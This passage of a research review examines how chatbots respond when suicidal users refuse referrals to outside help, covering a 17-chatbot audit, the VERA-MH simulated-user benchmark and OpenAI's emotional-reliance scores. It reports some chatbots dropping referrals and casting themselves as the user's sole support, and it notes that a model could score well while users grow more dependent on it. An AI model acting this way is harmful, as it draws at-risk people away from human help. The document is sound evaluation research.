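Nepal and colleagues measured persistence as the number of refusals after which a chatbot was still recommending outside help. The average ranged from 0.01 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Chatbots persisted for only 1.26 more refusals when users disclosed an intention to act than when they disclosed passive ideation, so the choice of chatbot mattered much more than the severity of the disclosure.

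The table shows seven of the 17 chatbots. The first and last columns give the share of conversations, and the other three give the share of replies to a refusal.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety | Asked about obstacles to getting help | Offered to keep talking | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
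| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 11.0% | 0.1% | 26.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 54.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 96.7% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 97.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.0% |

Chatbots that stopped referring users to outside help sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.80, where −1 would mean one was the exact reverse of the other. In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave crisis numbers in its first reply. After the user refused once, it said that it was there and wasn't going anywhere, and it asked about safety but no longer mentioned anyone else.

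The correlation was still −0.74 when the team compared only the replies to the first refusal. This comparison accounted for conversation length, since a persistent chatbot replied to up to ten refusals in each conversation, while one that gave up at once replied to only one. However, part of the correlation may come from differences between a few companies, because the 17 chatbots included four versions of Claude and several from OpenAI and Google.

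In all five pairs of consecutive chatbot versions the team tested, the newer version persisted less. The average fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs but changed little in the Gemini pair and the two Claude pairs. Five pairs from three companies are too few to show a trend across the industry, but they do show that a newer model isn't necessarily better at this part of the conversation and that developers need to test each release.

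#### Why a checklist misses the difference

A first referral is easy to specify and score. California requires companion chatbots to give one, and years of criticism have prepared developers for it. If the user refuses it, respecting the user's wishes conflicts with getting other people involved. Nepal and colleagues point out that current laws and evaluation frameworks don't specify what a chatbot should do in that case. Training probably leads each developer's models to handle the conflict differently, perhaps without anyone having decided how. The study can't show why the models behaved as they did.

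On the relationship view, the main test would be how the chatbot responds when the user says it is the only one they can talk to. It can accept that role or encourage them to confide in other people too. A reviewer who applied a checklist to each reply separately could approve either response, because telling a lonely person that you are there for them is not harmful in itself.

#### Why more persistence is not always better

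Gemini 3.7 Flash persisted the most in recommending outside help, but it asked about the user's safety in only 2.0% of its replies to refusals and hardly ever offered to keep talking. A person who hears the same recommendation ten times may close the app. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2.0% asked what was stopping the user from getting it. The three most persistent chatbots wrote about half of the 8,818 replies, so this figure mainly reflects chatbots that kept repeating the referral. But none of the 17 chatbots asked about obstacles often, although gatekeeper training treats asking about them as part of persuading someone to accept help.

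The measure also stops counting at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that spends one reply listening and then recommends help again gets the same score as one that never does. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest persistence, but it recommended help again in 76% of conversations after the user changed the subject, compared with 1.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A friend who drops the subject and raises it again later may do better than one who never stops, but nobody has tested which approach leads more people to seek help.

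The script created a similar problem. The user gave the same refusals in the same order whatever the chatbot said, so a chatbot that asked a good question never got a useful answer. A real person might have admitted they were afraid of the hospital, and the chatbot could then have addressed that fear.

### Simulated users who can respond

VERA-MH, short for Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health, replaces the script with a language model that plays the user. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) developed this free test at Spring Health, a mental health company, and describe its current version in *VERA-MH*. The current version has 100 characters, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. They also differ in age, isolation, access to care and how openly they talk about suicidal thoughts. The team recommends two conversations of up to 30 turns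 with each character.

A third model then judges each conversation. It answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious failures. Once it finds a failure in one of the five areas below, it records the rating and moves to the next area.

| Area | Good practice | Example of a serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting risk | Notices statements that suggest risk | Ignores them |
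| Confirming risk | Asks directly about suicidal thoughts or safety | Never finds out whether the user is safe |
| Guiding to human care | Offers specific services and addresses obstacles to using them | Tries to replace human support |
| Supporting the user | Acknowledges pain without reinforcing suicidal thinking | Blames or shames the user |
| Keeping to an AI's limits | Reminds the user of those limits | Encourages reliance on AI instead of people |

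The first two areas are close to a checklist, while the others cover much of what matters under the relationship view. Because the judge reads the whole conversation, it can detect if a chatbot offers a crisis line early and later presents itself as a substitute for one.

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checked an earlier version of the judge against clinicians. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three reading each one. Their agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, scored 0.81 against their majority view, which is about as high as could be expected.

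But when clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst. The four models the team tried as judges also missed 15% to 23% of the failures that most clinicians considered potentially very harmful. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the scoring rules. Their agreement shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules are right.

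The ratings also show that testing only whether a chatbot notices risk would miss many failures to confirm it. Clinicians found that the chatbot had missed signs of risk in 1.5% of their ratings for noticing risk, but that it had failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe in 53.3% of their ratings for confirming risk. The rated chatbots were older models, and most first replies in the audit of 17 chatbots did ask about safety.

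The simulated users were less convincing than the judge. Clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication 3 out of 5. In only 36.5% of ratings did clinicians see the intended level of openness about suicidal thoughts. This mismatch matters because people who only hint at such thoughts are the hardest to recognize. In early versions, the simulated users wrote long, grammatical paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues then told them to leave if the conversation stopped being useful, and many broke off in apparent frustration. Real people also leave, but perhaps at different points and for other reasons.

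Each VERA-MH conversation starts without memory of earlier ones, so the test cannot show whether a chatbot behaves differently after a month of daily use. The test also runs through the developer interface and scores only the text, so it leaves out pop-ups and any human who might step in, such as a trusted contact who receives a notification. But testing one developer's model costs only about $220, which is cheap enough to repeat with every release.

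Some researchers simulate long conversations but still judge each reply separately. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues expanded the 18 reported cases they had collected into 2,160 scenarios that varied the user's age, gender and income. The simulated users grew steadily worse over three to five stages, based on clinical accounts of how each condition develops. A model then judged whether each reply made harm more or less likely, and it classed 37% as making matters worse. The team deliberately did not show this model the earlier conversation, so it could recognize a reply that was dangerous on its own but not a reasonable one that had become dangerous through repetition.

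### Developers' scores for emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. The test uses difficult conversations in which the user shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. Another model grades whether the replies follow OpenAI's rules, for example by encouraging contact with other people. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the score rose from 0.507 for the August version of GPT-5 to 0.976 for the October version.

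Clinicians' ratings suggest a smaller improvement than the automated score, which makes the problem look almost solved. The clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in conversations about emotional reliance. This is a different comparison, so it doesn't contradict the automated score. But clinicians reviewing replies about mental health, reliance and suicide agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so no automated grader could agree with all of them on every reply.

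OpenAI later replaced fixed conversations with simulated users who respond to the model and try to draw out bad replies. Its report *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the share of the model's messages that broke no safety rule. For emotional reliance, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961, compared with 0.989 for ChatGPT's previous model. The company did not consider this difference statistically significant. The score for self-harm fell significantly, from 0.967 to 0.901, so the share of messages that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%.

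OpenAI released the model anyway, because experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad replies, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. When it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI explained that its offline tests are close to a worst case and often begin with bad replies from older models, whereas measurements in live use show how common problems are. So a rare failure could become more common among the most vulnerable users without noticeably changing the overall figures. But the simulated users may also have behaved in ways that real users rarely do.

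A score per message can also make a model seem safer than it is. If 96.1% of messages are acceptable and failures occur independently, 55% of 20-reply conversations will contain at least one failure. The actual share is probably lower, because failures tend to cluster in certain conversations. Developers should also publish the share of conversations with a failure, since that is closer to what a user experiences.

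OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the danger is usually apparent only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI also ran these tests with notes on warning signs from earlier conversations. The tests go well beyond scoring isolated replies, but they still measure only what the model writes. The emotional reliance score also measures the model's writing rather than how much users rely on it. A model could tell every user to see more of their friends, score almost perfectly, and still leave some of them more dependent on it. OpenAI would have to follow the users to find out whether this happens.

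### Do the scores predict anything?

No one has yet shown that any of these scores predicts what happens to users at high risk. Validation studies compare automated judges with clinicians, who can be wrong about which reply will help. A developer might raise a model's VERA-MH rating by training it to ask about safety more often, but users might dislike the questions and leave sooner.

A model used as a judge can miss the same problems as the model it assesses, especially when both come from the same company. In the audit of 17 chatbots, a model from xAI coded what the replies said, and one of the chatbots was also from xAI. Nepal and colleagues had one human rater check 100 replies, and the rater and the model agreed on 90.9% of judgments. They measured persistence with a model from a company whose chatbots they weren't testing. These precautions are sensible, but they only confirm that the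 judge models labeled the replies accurately.

A scripted or simulated user can't be harmed, which makes these tests ethical but limits what they can establish. This limit matters most for the feedback position, which needs to know how a person's beliefs change in response to the chatbot. Testers can measure how readily a model agrees with a simulated user who grows more hopeless, but they need real people to find out whether that agreement makes anyone more hopeless.

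### A trial that would separate the views

Researchers could give people the same helpful passage about feeling like a burden in three situations: in an article, as a chatbot's first reply, and as a reply after weeks of daily conversation. Nobody appears to have run such a trial.

The main practical difficulty is that the same passage has to make sense as a reply to different people. Everyone could first write a few sentences about a time when they felt like a burden. The article group would write them in a private note and then read the passage on a magazine page, while the others would send them to the chatbot and get the passage as its reply. The passage would be general enough to follow almost anything they wrote, and all participants would have spent the same time putting the feeling into words.

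For the first four weeks of the trial, one randomly assigned group would talk to the chatbot every day, while two others would spend the same time on an activity without conversation, such as word games. A fourth group should also talk to the chatbot for four weeks, but then read the passage as an article. Without this group, a strong response to the late reply might only mean that a month of conversation had made people more receptive to advice from any source.

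Researchers would measure participants' suicidal ideation and feeling of being a burden just before and after the passage, the next day, and a month later. They would also ask whether participants had contacted someone they trusted within a week, because a person can feel better without doing anything that makes them safer.

| Comparison | Media position | Relationship position | Feedback position |
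|---|---|---|---|
| Article and first reply | About the same effect | The reply helps more if it makes people feel understood | Little difference until the conversation continues |
| First reply and late reply | About the same effect | The late reply has more effect | Little difference while the words are fixed |
| Late reply and article after weeks of chat | About the same effect | The late reply has more effect | Little difference until the conversation continues |

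Keeping the words fixed removes the process that is central to the feedback position. To test that process, half of each chatbot group could keep talking to the chatbot for another week, with the model writing its own replies. If the feedback position is right, their beliefs should begin to diverge from those of the people who stopped, depending on what the model wrote.

#### Protecting the participants

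The trial would use only words that clinicians expected to help, so no group would receive a harmful or dismissive reply. It would enroll adults with recent passive suicidal ideation who were already seeing a clinician, and exclude anyone with a plan, an intention to act or a recent attempt. Each person would make a safety plan before starting and keep their usual care throughout. Clinicians would read the conversations every day and call anyone whose risk seemed to be rising. An independent board could stop the trial.

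Participants would need to know in advance that the researchers had written some of what they would read, but not which parts. People in the four-week British trial grew sadder when they were about to lose access to their chatbot, so researchers would also need to end the study carefully. They could reduce chatbot use gradually and have a person call each participant afterward.

These protections would make the results less representative. People with a clinician and a safety plan have other support, and a chatbot may influence them less than it influences someone with nobody else to talk to. Calls from clinicians could also hide differences between the groups, so every group would need the same monitoring and the same rule for when to call. Researchers would also learn little from the trial about harmful replies.

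The trial would also have to be large. Researchers would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, which is roughly the benefit of recovery stories for vulnerable people. But the difference between two ways of delivering the same passage is probably smaller than the effect of the passage itself. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take nearly 1,600 people per group, or about 6,300 across the four groups. A smaller trial that found no difference would not show that the media position was right.

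If a trial of that size found that the passage had the same effect in every form, developers could check replies one at a time with more confidence. If the passage had much more effect late in a conversation, tests that always begin with a new user's first message would miss the conversations where a chatbot has the most influence.
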